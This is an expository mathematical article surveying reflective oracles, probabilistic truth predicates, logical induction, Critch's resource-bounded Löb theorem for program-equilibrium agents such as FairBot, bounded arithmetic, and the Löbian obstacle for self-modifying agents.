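- *Convex.* Rotating a circle by a quarter turn moves every point on it.
- *Continuous.* The map that sends numbers below 1/2 to 1 and all others to 0 jumps over the diagonal.

The oracle's rule has a jump of this kind, so Brouwer's theorem does not apply. Kakutani's theorem covers maps that assign to each point a set of permitted points. A fixed point is then a point in its own permitted set. The domain must again be non-empty, compact and convex, and each permitted set must be non-empty and convex. The map must also have a closed graph, meaning that if each yₙ is permitted for xₙ, and xₙ converges to x and yₙ to y, then y is permitted for x.

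The oracle satisfies these conditions because it can answer at random when the probability is exactly 1/2. At that point the permitted set is the whole interval from 0 to 1, which fills the gap in the graph with a vertical line. If the oracle had to give a definite answer, the permitted set would contain only 0 and 1. That set is not convex, and the reversing machine would have no solution.

### Probabilities in place of truth

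Tarski proved that no consistent theory containing arithmetic can define truth for its own language, because the diagonal lemma would then give a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is not true. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, a 2013 draft by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, replaces the truth predicate with a symbol P for the probability of a sentence. In *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hosted the work, called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

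The draft requires P to be coherent, meaning that one could obtain it by giving weights to the models of the language and letting P(φ) be the total weight of the models in which φ is true. P must also obey a reflection principle: if P(φ) lies strictly between the rational numbers a and b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b".

Requiring the converse as well brings the paradox back. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a forum post, gives the argument. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If the principle held in both directions, P(G) would be below 1 exactly when P assigned probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", which means exactly when P(G) = 1, a contradiction. With the one-way principle, P(G) must equal 1, and no contradiction follows. P then assigns probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is below 1, and also to the statements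 that it is above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. The probabilities P attributes to itself are therefore wrong by an infinitesimal amount.

To prove that such a P exists, the draft uses Kakutani's theorem:

1. The domain is the set of all coherent probability assignments that give probability 1 to the axioms of a chosen theory. This set is convex and compact, and it is non-empty if the theory is consistent.
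2. For each assignment P₁, collect every sentence of the form "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b" that is true of P₁.
3. The permitted set for P₁ consists of the assignments that give all these sentences probability 1. It is non-empty and convex.
4. The map has a closed graph, so some P belongs to its own permitted set. This P obeys the reflection principle.

Step 4 requires the strict inequalities, so the proof depends on allowing the infinitesimal error. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then every assignment close enough to P also gives φ a value strictly between them, and the corresponding certainty carries over to the limit. If the principle covered the endpoints as well, P(φ) could equal a while every assignment in the sequence gave φ a slightly lower value, and the argument would fail.

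The domain has infinitely many dimensions, one for each sentence. Kakutani's original theorem covers only finitely many, so the draft needs a generalisation, for which a comment on the forum post *Reflection in probabilistic logic* cites a textbook by Aliprantis and Border. The same comment corrects a misprint in the draft's theorem. As printed, the reflection principle covered only sentences that do not contain the symbol P, which made the theorem trivial, although the proof establishes the intended result. The axioms for coherence also had a gap. Commenters on the walkthrough could not derive from them that "φ and ψ" has the same probability as "ψ and φ". Requiring logically equivalent sentences to have equal probabilities fixes this.

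P is not unique. If a sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2", the reflection principle forces P(G) = 1/2, as with the reversing machine. But if a sentence T is equivalent to "P(T) > 1/2", the principle allows P(T) to be 0, 1/2 or 1. The existence proof still works if it is restricted to assignments with P(T) = 1, or to those with P(T) = 0.

No program can compute P, even roughly. If the theory is consistent and contains arithmetic, P gives probability 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one. A program that calculated P to within 1/4 could therefore separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which logicians have proved impossible. The theorem also does not settle what probability P gives to general claims about itself. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, another forum post, proves that P must give probability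 0 to the statement that P is coherent and a version of the reflection principle holds.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues apply the same method to programs. For any machine M and rational number p, their reflective oracle answers whether the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p. M may flip coins and call the same oracle. An ordinary halting oracle cannot do this because it predicts only machines that have no access to it.

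The unknowns in the existence proof are two infinite lists, one giving the probability of "yes" for each question and the other giving the probability that each machine outputs 1. The threshold rule from the example determines which answers are permitted. One step of computation determines which output probabilities are permitted. For example, a machine about to flip a fair coin gets the average of the values for its two possible next states. Kakutani's theorem, again in its infinite-dimensional form, shows that some pair of lists satisfies both conditions. If a machine may run forever, the oracle can assign the probability of that happening to either output.

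An agent can use such an oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. It builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability ½(u₁ − u₀ + 1), where u₁ and u₀ are the expected utilities of the actions on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is "yes". The oracle answers "yes" if action 1 is better and "no" if action 0 is better, and it may answer randomly if they are equally good.

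In Matching Pennies, let x be the probability that the matcher plays heads, and y the probability that the mismatcher does. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss 0, the matcher's question to the oracle reduces to whether y > 1/2, and the mismatcher's to whether 1 − x > 1/2. The only solution is x = y = 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the agents' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their questions correctly. These agents therefore defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual defection is the only equilibrium. FairBots cooperate in the same game because their equations are different.

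The answers to a finite set of questions can be computed if the machines in those questions ask only questions from the set, and there is a limit on how many each one asks. One can then construct a finite game whose Nash equilibria provide the answers, and use any algorithm for finding equilibria. With n questions and at most B calls per machine, the game has n(2B + 1) players. But no program can act as a reflective oracle for all questions. It would have to separate the programs that output 1 from those that output 0, while still giving some answer about those that never halt, which is impossible for the same reason that P is uncomputable.

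### Players that learn each other's strategies

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game can learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium without knowing each other's strategies in advance, if each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to satisfy because the other players are also choosing best responses to their own beliefs. The set of strategies that players consider possible must therefore contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set.

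*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a small set of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or forever, but defects permanently once anyone has defected. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the set. However, the set covers only this one game. The set of all strategies is too large because it is uncountable, and beliefs can't assign positive probability to uncountably many strategies. The set of computable strategies fails too, because a best response to beliefs about all of them is generally not computable.

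*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) uses strategies that a machine can compute with a reflective oracle. A player can estimate what any such strategy will do without running it, by asking the oracle whether a probability is above 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. The player can then combine these estimates into a forecast, calculate the value of each action, and use the oracle again to choose between actions whose values are too close to tell apart. A machine with the oracle can do all of this, so the best response is also in the set of strategies. The construction needs no new fixed-point theorem, because the oracle already provides the fixed point.

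The 2016 paper was mainly about players who don't know what game they are playing. It suggested that its method also met Kalai and Lehrer's conditions for known games, but according to Wyeth and colleagues, it neither proved this nor constructed the necessary set of strategies. Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor worked on both the 2016 and 2025 papers. For the nine years between them, anyone who cited the 2016 result as a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem was relying on an unproved claim.

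The 2025 paper proves this by constructing a single strategy, ζ. For every strategy π in the set, ζ gives each sequence of moves at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that π gives it. If each player uses ζ to forecast the others' moves and plays a best response, then for every ε > 0, with probability 1, play eventually stays close to an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategy. When the game is unknown, the players use Thompson sampling, in which they pick a possible environment at random according to their beliefs and act for a while as if it were the real one. In any computable game, the probability that such a player's strategy is within ε of the best response tends to 1.

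Both guarantees concern the limit and give no bound on how many rounds the players need, so they imply nothing about play after any given number of rounds.

The players' strategies are also computable only in the limit. This means a program can produce approximations that converge to the right value, but there may be no way to tell how close the current approximation is. A designer could run the program for a year and get an answer to each question without knowing which answers would later change. Fallenstein and colleagues' existence proof gave no way to find an oracle, but the 2016 paper proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues extend this result to machines with more than two possible outputs.

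### Logical induction

A logical inductor runs as an ordinary program. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language, including sentences about its own probabilities, and revises them over time. It treats each probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm must set these prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

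The algorithm has to set the day's prices based on the trades, which depend on the prices. Brouwer's theorem shows that suitable prices exist. It gives a fixed point for the map that raises the price of a sentence when the traders want to buy it and lowers it when they want to sell, keeping it between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, any sentence the traders still want to buy is priced at 1 and any they still want to sell is priced at 0, so they cannot profit from either trade.

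The map must be continuous, so traders may change their orders only gradually as the price changes. A trader who bought below 1/2 and sold at 1/2 or above could leave the map with no fixed point. This restriction lets the algorithm handle a version of the liar paradox, the sentence "today's price for this sentence is below 1/2", whose prices on successive days tend to 1/2.

Only finitely many sentences are traded on any day, so the algorithm can search through lists of rational prices until it finds one close enough to a fixed point. It allows a small possible loss each day, and these losses have a finite total over all days. The search always ends, but it is far too slow to be practical.

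The fixed points of each day's map need not be unique, and the profit requirement constrains the prices even less. Changing the prices on finitely many days cannot create unlimited profits, so a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after such a change. Two logical inductors could therefore give opposite probabilities to the same sentence on any particular day. In the limit, both must assign probability 1 to provable sentences and 0 to refutable ones. If an agent has to act on today's price, the theorem alone gives it no reason to trust that price.

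### Which solution would agents reach?

Suppose two agents with a reflective oracle each choose 0 or 1, and both win if their choices match. Each agent asks the oracle whether the other will choose 1 with probability above 1/2. The solutions are the same as for the copying machine: both choose 0, both choose 1, or both choose at random and match half the time. The theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues shows that a reflective oracle exists for each of these equilibria.

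If the agents share an oracle, they reach the same equilibrium, though it may be the one where they match only half the time. If each has its own oracle, one agent may always choose 0 and the other always 1. Each oracle would be correct if both agents used it, but together they produce an outcome that is not an equilibrium. Raising the payoff for matching on 1 wouldn't help, because matching on 0 would still be an equilibrium.

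The theorems about learning players also assume that all players share one oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe the reflective oracle as selecting a "commonly-known fixed point", and they add that equilibria arise naturally only insofar as it is natural to give the players a common oracle. Their proof that the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth uses a set of strategies defined relative to that oracle. If an opponent used a different oracle, its strategy might fall outside the set, and the proof would no longer apply. The assumption is still needed when the oracle is computed in the limit, because two designers could choose programs that converge to different oracles.

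Modal agents avoid this problem in a given match because their equations have only one solution, but a designer still has to choose the equations. Barasz and colleagues list games with several attractive outcomes as an open problem, noting that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining problem.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the outcome depends on the rule that agents follow. Its agents predict their own actions along with everything else, and treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Such an agent can have reason to cooperate with an exact copy in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where the agents of Fallenstein and colleagues would defect. The first half of the paper assumes a grain of truth and proves that the agents approach a state where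 each responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. The second half uses reflective oracles to construct agents that satisfy this assumption, with beliefs that cover all computable universes. Even for these agents, the theorem does not establish convergence to the stronger equilibrium the paper defines, which depends on how similar the agents really are.

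Even when there is only one solution, a reasonable procedure may fail to find it. Suppose a predictor starts with a guess about the reversing machine, works out what the machine would do if the oracle answered according to that guess, and uses the result as its next guess. Starting from 0, it alternates between 1 and 0 and never settles at 1/2. If it instead bases each prediction on the average of all its earlier results, that average approaches 1/2. With the copying machine, both procedures go to 1 from any starting guess above 1/2 and to 0 from any below, so they reach the third solution, 1/2, only if they start there.

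## Does the result hold when proofs must be short?

FairBot and PrudentBot search through every proof, which a program that has to make a move cannot do. Barasz and colleagues describe a FiniteFairBot, which checks all proofs up to some length N and cooperates if one of them shows that its opponent cooperates. They claim that two such agents cooperate if N is large enough, based on "the bounded version of Löb's Theorem", but they do not state that theorem.

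MIRI later acknowledged that people had objected to the infinite searches and worried that some of the results would not carry over to finite computation. Critch recalls in the blog post *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that several people told him they expected bounded agents to cooperate too. He had never seen a satisfactory proof and was a little suspicious, since a result can be hard to write up because it is false. The closest existing work was by the logician Pavel Pudlák, but Critch found that Pudlák's results "weren't quite applicable" to these agents.

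### Why a length limit changes the theorem

Let S be the agent's proof system, for example PA, and let □ₙP mean that P has a proof in S of at most n characters. The limit is on characters because only finitely many strings have n characters or fewer, so a program can check them all. A limit on lines would not achieve this, since a line can be any length.

Löb's theorem becomes false if □P is replaced by □ₙP, because S proves □ₙP → P for every sentence P and every particular n, whether or not S proves P. The proof checks each string of up to n characters. If one is a proof of P, S proves P, and if none is, S proves ¬□ₙP. The conditional follows in both cases, even when P is "0 = 1". *On the provability logic of bounded arithmetic* (Berarducci and Verbrugge, 1993) uses a form of this fact called the small reflection principle, which holds even in systems much weaker than PA.

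But a proof that checks every string is extremely long, so a correct bounded theorem has to limit the length of the proof of the conditional as well as the lengths of the proofs that the conditional mentions.

In a 1986 paper, Pudlák studied how long the proofs of the sentences ¬□ₙ⊥ must be, where ¬□ₙ⊥ states that no contradiction has a proof of n or fewer characters. A system like PA proves this sentence for each n. The shortest proof is no longer than some fixed power of n, but it is at least as long as n^ε for some fixed ε above 0. A length limit thus turns an unprovable statement into a provable one, though the proof gets longer as the limit increases. For example, PA cannot prove that the unlimited FairBot defects against DefectBot, but for each k it can prove that a FairBot that searches only proofs of up to k characters defects.

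Critch says Pudlák's work was difficult to apply because the agents' definitions often refer to the lengths of the proofs being written about them. He thought he could have obtained the result quickly by citing Pudlák without that complication.

### Critch's bounded theorem

Critch published his own proof as a preprint in 2016 and in a journal in 2019, as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. He avoids the false version of the theorem by requiring S to prove the conditional for all large k in a single proof, which rules out checking the strings separately for each k.

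The theorem uses a proof expansion function, E, which gives how much longer a proof becomes when it is described in S. The three derivability conditions take the following forms, where lg k is the base-2 logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of binary digits in k.

- *Bounded D1.* If S proves A(k) for all k, then S also proves that each A(k) has a proof of at most C·lg k characters, for some constant C. This proof is the general one with the digits of k filled in.
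- *Bounded D2.* Joining a proof of A → B to a proof of A gives a proof of B. Its length is the sum of the two lengths plus a small overhead.
- *Bounded D3.* S proves □ₙA → □ₕ□ₙA, where h = E(n).

The theorem concerns a statement p(k) and a computable function f(k) that eventually exceeds E(c·lg k) for every constant c. Suppose S proves that, for all k above some number, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) holds. By the theorem, there is a threshold k̂ such that S proves p(k) for all k above k̂.

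Each line of the proof below is a theorem of S for all sufficiently large k. The subscripts stand for lengths: n = f(k), m = g(k) for a function g that we are free to choose, h = E(m), r = C·lg k, and s = m + h + r.

| Line | Theorem of S | What the line uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ(k) ↔ (□ₘψ(k) → p(k)) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □ₘψ(k) → (□ₕ□ₘψ(k) → □ₛp(k)) | line 1, bounded D1 and D2 |
| 3 | □ₘψ(k) → □ₕ□ₘψ(k) | bounded D3 |
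| 4 | □ₘψ(k) → □ₛp(k) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □ₘψ(k) → □ₙp(k) | line 4 and s ≤ n |
| 6 | □ₘψ(k) → p(k) | line 5 and the hypothesis |
| 7 | ψ(k) | lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | □ᵣψ(k) | line 7 and bounded D1 |
| 9 | □ₘψ(k) | line 8 and r ≤ m |
| 10 | p(k) | lines 6 and 9 |

Without the subscripts, this is the ordinary proof of Löb's theorem. The additions are the two inequalities in lines 5 and 9. The length m must be large enough for a proof of ψ(k) to fit, but small enough for a description of that proof to fit within f(k).

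To apply the theorem to FairBot, let p(k) be "a FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy", and let f(k) = k. FairBot's rule satisfies the theorem's hypothesis, so S proves that the two agents cooperate for all k above k̂. The agents do cooperate for large enough k, even if S is unsound, because their own search finds a proof that they cooperate. By bounded D1, the statement for a particular k has a proof of about C·lg k characters, which is within the search limit once k is larger than that.

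Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report that this outcome surprises most people. They asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two such agents would do. After five minutes of discussion, about 95 per cent guessed that the searches would run out and both agents would defect.

### How large does the limit have to be?

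The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, and Critch and colleagues list calculating the necessary proof lengths as an open problem. To illustrate what the threshold depends on, suppose, with invented numbers, that E(x) = 10x, f(k) = k, and the overhead r is 1,000·lg k.

Critch's preprint suggests choosing g(k) = √(lg k · E⁻¹(f(k))), which in this example is √(k·lg k/10). Line 9 requires 1,000·lg k ≤ √(k·lg k/10), which simplifies to k ≥ 10,000,000·lg k. For large k, this holds from about 280 million, where lg k is about 28. The proof of ψ(k) then takes about 28,000 characters, and the total in line 5 is about 337,000, far below the limit of 280 million. At 5,000 characters a page, that limit is 56,000 pages.

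Most of that length comes from the choice of g. If we knew the overhead exactly, we could set g(k) = 1,000·lg k, which would make line 9 true automatically. Line 5 would then require k ≥ 12,000·lg k, and the threshold would drop to about 212,000 characters. The agents might also cooperate below any threshold this proof provides, because the theorem doesn't cover smaller limits.

The form of E matters more than these constants. The preprint estimates without proof that E is roughly linear, and Critch and colleagues state linearity as an assumption about the proof system. The estimate requires an efficient notation for numbers. PA's official numerals use one successor symbol for each unit, so the numeral for a proof's million-digit code number would be far too long for any computer to store. Efficient systems avoid this by using binary numerals and a coding in which a proof's code number has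 about as many digits as the proof has characters.

The theorem would still apply if E grew somewhat faster than linearly. If E(x) = x², then E(c·lg k) = c²(lg k)², which k eventually exceeds for every c. But if E(x) = 2ˣ, then E(c·lg k) = kᶜ, and k never exceeds kᶜ when c is 1 or more. The growth condition then fails, so the theorem no longer applies to FairBots with limit k. They might still cooperate, but someone would have to prove it another way.

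### Agents with different limits and different code

The basic theorem covers two FairBots with the same limit. If one has limit i and the other has limit j, and j is enormous, the first agent may be unable to write down its opponent's code within i characters. Critch therefore lets the limit grow with ℓ, the length of the opponent's code. An agent with parameter k is G-fair if it provably cooperates whenever there is a proof of length at most k + G(ℓ) that the opponent cooperates with it. Critch proves that any two G-fair agents cooperate if both parameters are large enough.

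The extra allowance can be substantial, although Critch's blog post calls it "a small term". The theorem requires the allowance, G(ℓ), to be greater than 6·f(2^ℓ), for a function f that meets the growth condition. If E is linear, f(k) = (lg k)² is enough. If the opponent's program is 1,000 characters long, f(2^1,000) is then 1,000², or a million, so the allowance must exceed 6 million characters.

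The result holds for agents with different code and different limits, as long as both are G-fair, so it is much more general than cooperation between copies. Critch and colleagues also prove a version for agents that randomise. Each agent cooperates with probability q if it proves that the other cooperates with probability at least q. For large k, both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q is 0.9.

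The guarantee against exploitation carries over more easily. Critch and colleagues derive it from the assumption that the proof checker is sound. If the opponent always halts, the consistency of S is enough, as it is for the unlimited FairBot.

### Which other results carry over?

Critch and colleagues are more cautious about the other modal agents than Barasz and colleagues were. They write that it is unclear whether existing results in logic are enough to establish bounded versions of all modal agents, and they pose several simple matches as open problems.

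Besides FairBot, three of their agents appear in these matches. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. CIMCIC cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. DIMCID defects if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies the opponent's defection. The middle column of the table follows from a calculation in GL, assuming PA is consistent.

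| Match | Unlimited search | Search up to k characters, for large k |
|---|---|---|
| CUPOD against its copy | both defect | both defect |
| FairBot against CIMCIC | both cooperate | both cooperate |
| FairBot against CUPOD | FairBot defects, CUPOD cooperates | posed as an open problem, with the same outcome conjectured |
| CUPOD against CIMCIC | CUPOD cooperates, CIMCIC defects | posed as an open problem |
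| FairBot against DIMCID | both defect | posed as an open problem, but the bounded theorem settles it: both defect |

In the two matches that remain open, neither agent finds the proof it looks for when search is unlimited. GL handles this easily because it can express that no proof exists. Critch's theorem only shows that certain proofs exist, so it gives no direct way to show that a search fails.

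The last match is simpler than Critch and colleagues suggest. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects against some opponent. A few more lines then prove "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects", because the first half is false. DIMCID finds this proof and defects. Since a short proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, the bounded theorem implies that it does defect once k is large enough. If S is consistent, FairBot will not find a proof that DIMCID cooperates, so it defects too.

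This argument does not depend on who the opponent is, so it also covers CooperateBot. In an exercise, Critch and colleagues give mutual cooperation as the outcome when DIMCID plays CooperateBot. That is correct for small k, but for large k their lemma implies that DIMCID defects, so an agent designed to defect only in self-defence behaves like DefectBot. Critch's blog post describes another agent, IndignationBot, that also defects against every opponent, including CooperateBot.

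Critch and colleagues also leave open whether a bounded PrudentBot exists, though they say the problem may be easy. One plausible construction limits both of PrudentBot's searches to k characters and keeps the DefectBot test in PA+1. PA+1 has a single proof, covering all k, that this agent defects against DefectBot. The proof for a particular k takes only about C·lg k characters, and PA can verify this. The agent therefore passes its own DefectBot test for all large k, and only the equation that Critch's theorem solves remains. To complete the proof, someone would have to check the bounded derivability conditions for PA+1 and write out the overheads.

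### A short proof can still be hard to find

The theorem shows that a proof exists within the limit, but not that an agent can find it in a reasonable time. The agents that Critch and colleagues describe try strings in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. In the numerical example, the proof of ψ(k) had about 28,000 characters. Even with an alphabet of two characters, there are more than 10^8,000 strings of that length.

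Caspar Oesterheld has argued that this makes proof search impractical, and prefers programs that simulate each other. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If the designers put the proof of cooperation at the front of the list, both agents find it in a fraction of a second. Unlike the first-proof agent, FairBot looks for a proof of only one sentence, so the order affects how long it takes but not what it does.

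Putting the proof first works only when the designers know roughly what the opponent's code will look like, and the theorem was meant to remove that requirement. Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and how much the implementations may vary. They propose building a FairBot in a proof assistant, software that helps people write and check proofs, and conjecture that two copies would cooperate on an ordinary retail computer.

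### Could the threshold be a non-standard number?

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, accepted that Critch's theorem might be correct but doubted that it applied to real agents. An agent cannot determine by first-order reasoning whether it is working in one of PA's non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. Stevens argued that in such a model the threshold k̂ could be one of these extra numbers. The theorem would then describe only FairBots that nobody can run, because their limit is larger than any ordinary number.

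Whether the objection succeeds depends on where "there is a threshold" appears in the theorem. Compare these two statements:

- S proves that there is a number m such that p(k) holds for all k above m.
- There is a number m such that S proves that p(k) holds for all k above m.

If Critch had proved only the former, Stevens would have a point, because a system can prove that a threshold exists without proving that any particular number is one. For example, let q(k) be "if some number codes a contradiction in PA, then some number below k does". PA proves that q(k) holds from some point on, because q(k) is always true if there is no contradiction, and true for every k above the contradiction's code if there is one. But suppose PA is consistent and proves that q(k) holds for every k above a particular threshold, such as a million. PA can also prove that no number up to a million codes a contradiction,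 so it would prove its own consistency, which is impossible for a consistent PA. The same argument rules out every other number.

Critch's theorem places "there is a k̂" outside the claim about what S proves, so k̂ is an ordinary number, written out as a numeral in the statement that S proves. Anyone who knows E, f, g and the overheads can calculate it from the inequalities in lines 5 and 9. Stevens's formula places "there is a k̂" in the same position, but he then reinterprets the entire formula inside a non-standard model. Critch's theorem is about strings that a real program can write down, and for each ordinary k above k̂ the proof of p(k) is an ordinary finite string. The objection therefore fails, and only the size of k̂ is uncertain.

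### A premise missing from the theorem

Non-standard numbers do cause a problem elsewhere in the proof. Lines 5 and 9 are theorems of S, so S has to prove the two inequalities. The preprint assumes only that f satisfies the growth condition, which makes the inequalities true for large k. It then uses them inside S without assuming that S can prove them.

The theorem as worded is false without this premise. Let S be PA, and let f(k) = k unless k codes a PA proof of a contradiction, in which case f(k) = 0. Let p(k) be the statement that k does not code such a proof. PA is consistent, so f(k) = k for every k, and f is computable and satisfies the growth condition.

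PA also proves the theorem's hypothesis, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) holds. If k codes a contradiction, then f(k) = 0, and no proof has zero characters, so the "if" part is false. If k does not code a contradiction, then p(k) is true. The theorem would therefore give a number k̂ such that PA proves p(k) for all k above k̂. PA can check the remaining numbers one at a time, so it would prove that no number codes a contradiction, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

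The proof fails at line 5. PA cannot rule out that some huge number codes a contradiction, so it cannot prove that f stays above the required length. As with Rosser's and Feferman's predicates, two definitions can agree on every ordinary number even though PA cannot prove it.

The remedy is to add the premise that S proves both inequalities for all k above some particular number. FairBot is unaffected, because its f(k) is k, and PA proves that k eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of lg k. The theorem also still applies to ⌊k/2⌋ (k/2 rounded down), which Critch and colleagues use for CIMCIC, and to (lg k)². The risk is in applying it to a function defined through a search or a special case just because that function grows fast enough.

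Critch and colleagues restate the theorem as a special case of Theorem 4.2 in the 2019 article. They require f to be increasing, but this does not exclude the counterexample, because f(k) = k is increasing. They also do not require S to prove the growth condition. Anyone who relies on the 2019 article should check that its statement of the theorem includes this last requirement.

The 2022 restatement also misstates the growth condition. It requires f(k) > c·lg k for "some positive constant c", but the proof needs this for every c. For example, f(k) = (lg k)/100 satisfies the weaker condition, but that many characters are too few to write k down. Suppose S writes every number out in full, and let p(k) be "k ≠ k". No proof of p(k) fits within (lg k)/100 characters, because the sentence alone is longer than that. The lemma's hypothesis is then trivially true, and the lemma would conclude that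 S proves "k ≠ k".

### Weak arithmetics and NP = coNP

One can model an agent with limited resources by limiting the length of its proofs, or by weakening its axioms so that it can reason only about calculations of manageable size. Bounded arithmetic is the study of systems weakened in this way. One of them, IΔ₀+Ω₁, allows induction only for formulas whose quantifiers are all bounded. It guarantees that a number of about x^(lg x) exists for every x, but not that 2ˣ does. Samuel Buss's system S¹₂ is closely related, and its proofs correspond to calculations that take polynomial time.

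Berarducci and Verbrugge confirm that IΔ₀+Ω₁ satisfies the derivability conditions and Löb's theorem, provided that the numerals are binary and the coding is efficient. FairBots that search for proofs in this system therefore still cooperate. Nobody knows whether GL is the complete provability logic of IΔ₀+Ω₁. *Provability and Interpretability Logics with Restricted Realizations* (Icard and Joosten 2012, posted online in 2020) calls the provability logic of systems like S¹₂ a "long standing open question".

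Solovay's theorem assumes that the system proves S → □S for every Σ1 sentence S, and this premise causes the difficulty. IΔ₀+Ω₁ can prove the special case D3 because checking a proof is quick. The general case is harder because checking an arbitrary Σ1 sentence may take too long.

Berarducci and Verbrugge connect this to a famous problem in complexity theory, whether NP equals coNP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short certificate that one can check quickly, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. For example, the question of whether some assignment of truth values makes a logical formula true is in NP, since such an assignment is a certificate, while the question of whether no assignment does is in coNP. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ.

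Suppose IΔ₀+Ω₁ could prove that, for every unsatisfiable formula F (one that no assignment makes true), the system has a proof that F is unsatisfiable. The system can prove that an object exists for every input only if the object's length is at most polynomial in the length of the input. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a polynomial-length proof that it is unsatisfiable. These proofs would serve as short certificates, so NP would equal coNP.

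If NP and coNP differ, then IΔ₀+Ω₁ cannot prove S → □S in the general form, where S contains a variable such as F. That would not settle what its provability logic is. Solovay's argument needs the principle only for individual sentences, and Berarducci and Verbrugge could not rule out that the system proves it for each one. It might also be possible to prove GL complete for the system without the principle.

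Berarducci and Verbrugge obtained partial results by adapting Solovay's method. Their construction works for finite trees in which each branching point, other than the root, has at most one immediate successor that is not an end point. If a formula fails on such a tree, then some instance of it is unprovable in IΔ₀+Ω₁. They also prove that some formulas hold on all these trees but are not in the theory's provability logic.

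The open question matters little for matches between particular modal agents, because their moves reduce to formulas without propositional letters. A Σ1-sound system that satisfies Löb's theorem proves such a formula only if GL does, and Icard and Joosten note that their result about these formulas covers IΔ₀+Ω₁. The question does affect arguments about opponents in general, where one infers that the agent's system fails to prove some instance of a formula because GL doesn't prove the formula.

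No solution appears to have been published since. *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 118* (2025), a survey of bounded arithmetic, treats a breakthrough in complexity theory as still out of reach. According to the survey, results about which complexity bounds these weak systems can prove are significant progress in the meantime.

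## Can the agent trust its own reasoning?

An agent that builds a successor needs a guarantee that whatever the successor proves is true, which is more general than the proof about a single move that FairBot needs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analysed this problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The problem also arises for a program that considers rewriting its own code, because the rewritten program is in effect a successor.

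### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose a parent agent reasons in a system S that contains PA. It takes an action only if it finds a proof in S that the action will achieve its goal. It is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule and also reasons in S. For any action b open to the successor, let P be the sentence "if the successor takes b, the goal is achieved".

1. The parent can read the successor's code, so it can prove that if the successor takes b, then □P, where □ means provability in S.
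2. To approve the successor, the parent needs P itself, for every b. Having □P is not enough.
3. It could get from □P to P if S proved □P → P.
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves □P → P only if S proves P.

So the parent can rely on the successor's judgement about b only if S already proves, without appealing to that judgement, that b would achieve the goal. If there is even one available action for which S cannot prove this, the argument fails, although the successor would never take an action without such a proof. This requirement defeats the purpose of building a successor to handle situations its parent cannot work through in advance.

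Weaver (2013) describes a simpler case in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*. A machine builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own system. When the assistant reports that it has proved a sentence, the machine learns only that a proof exists. It has to fetch the proof and check every line before it can act, even though it knows the check will succeed.

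| Premise | Why the argument needs it |
|---|---|
| The parent acts only on proof | Otherwise, strong evidence for P might be enough |
| Both agents use S | Löb's theorem limits a system's trust in its own proofs, not in those of a weaker system |
| The successor may use proofs of any length | S does prove □ₙP → P for each fixed length n |
| D1, D2 and D3 | Löb's theorem depends on them |
| Trust takes the form □P → P | Löb's theorem does not rule out other forms of trust |

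A parent could therefore approve a successor that accepts only proofs of up to n characters, though the parent's own proof of □ₙP → P might be extremely long. A single proof covering every n would amount to a proof of □P → P, and Löb's theorem would apply again.

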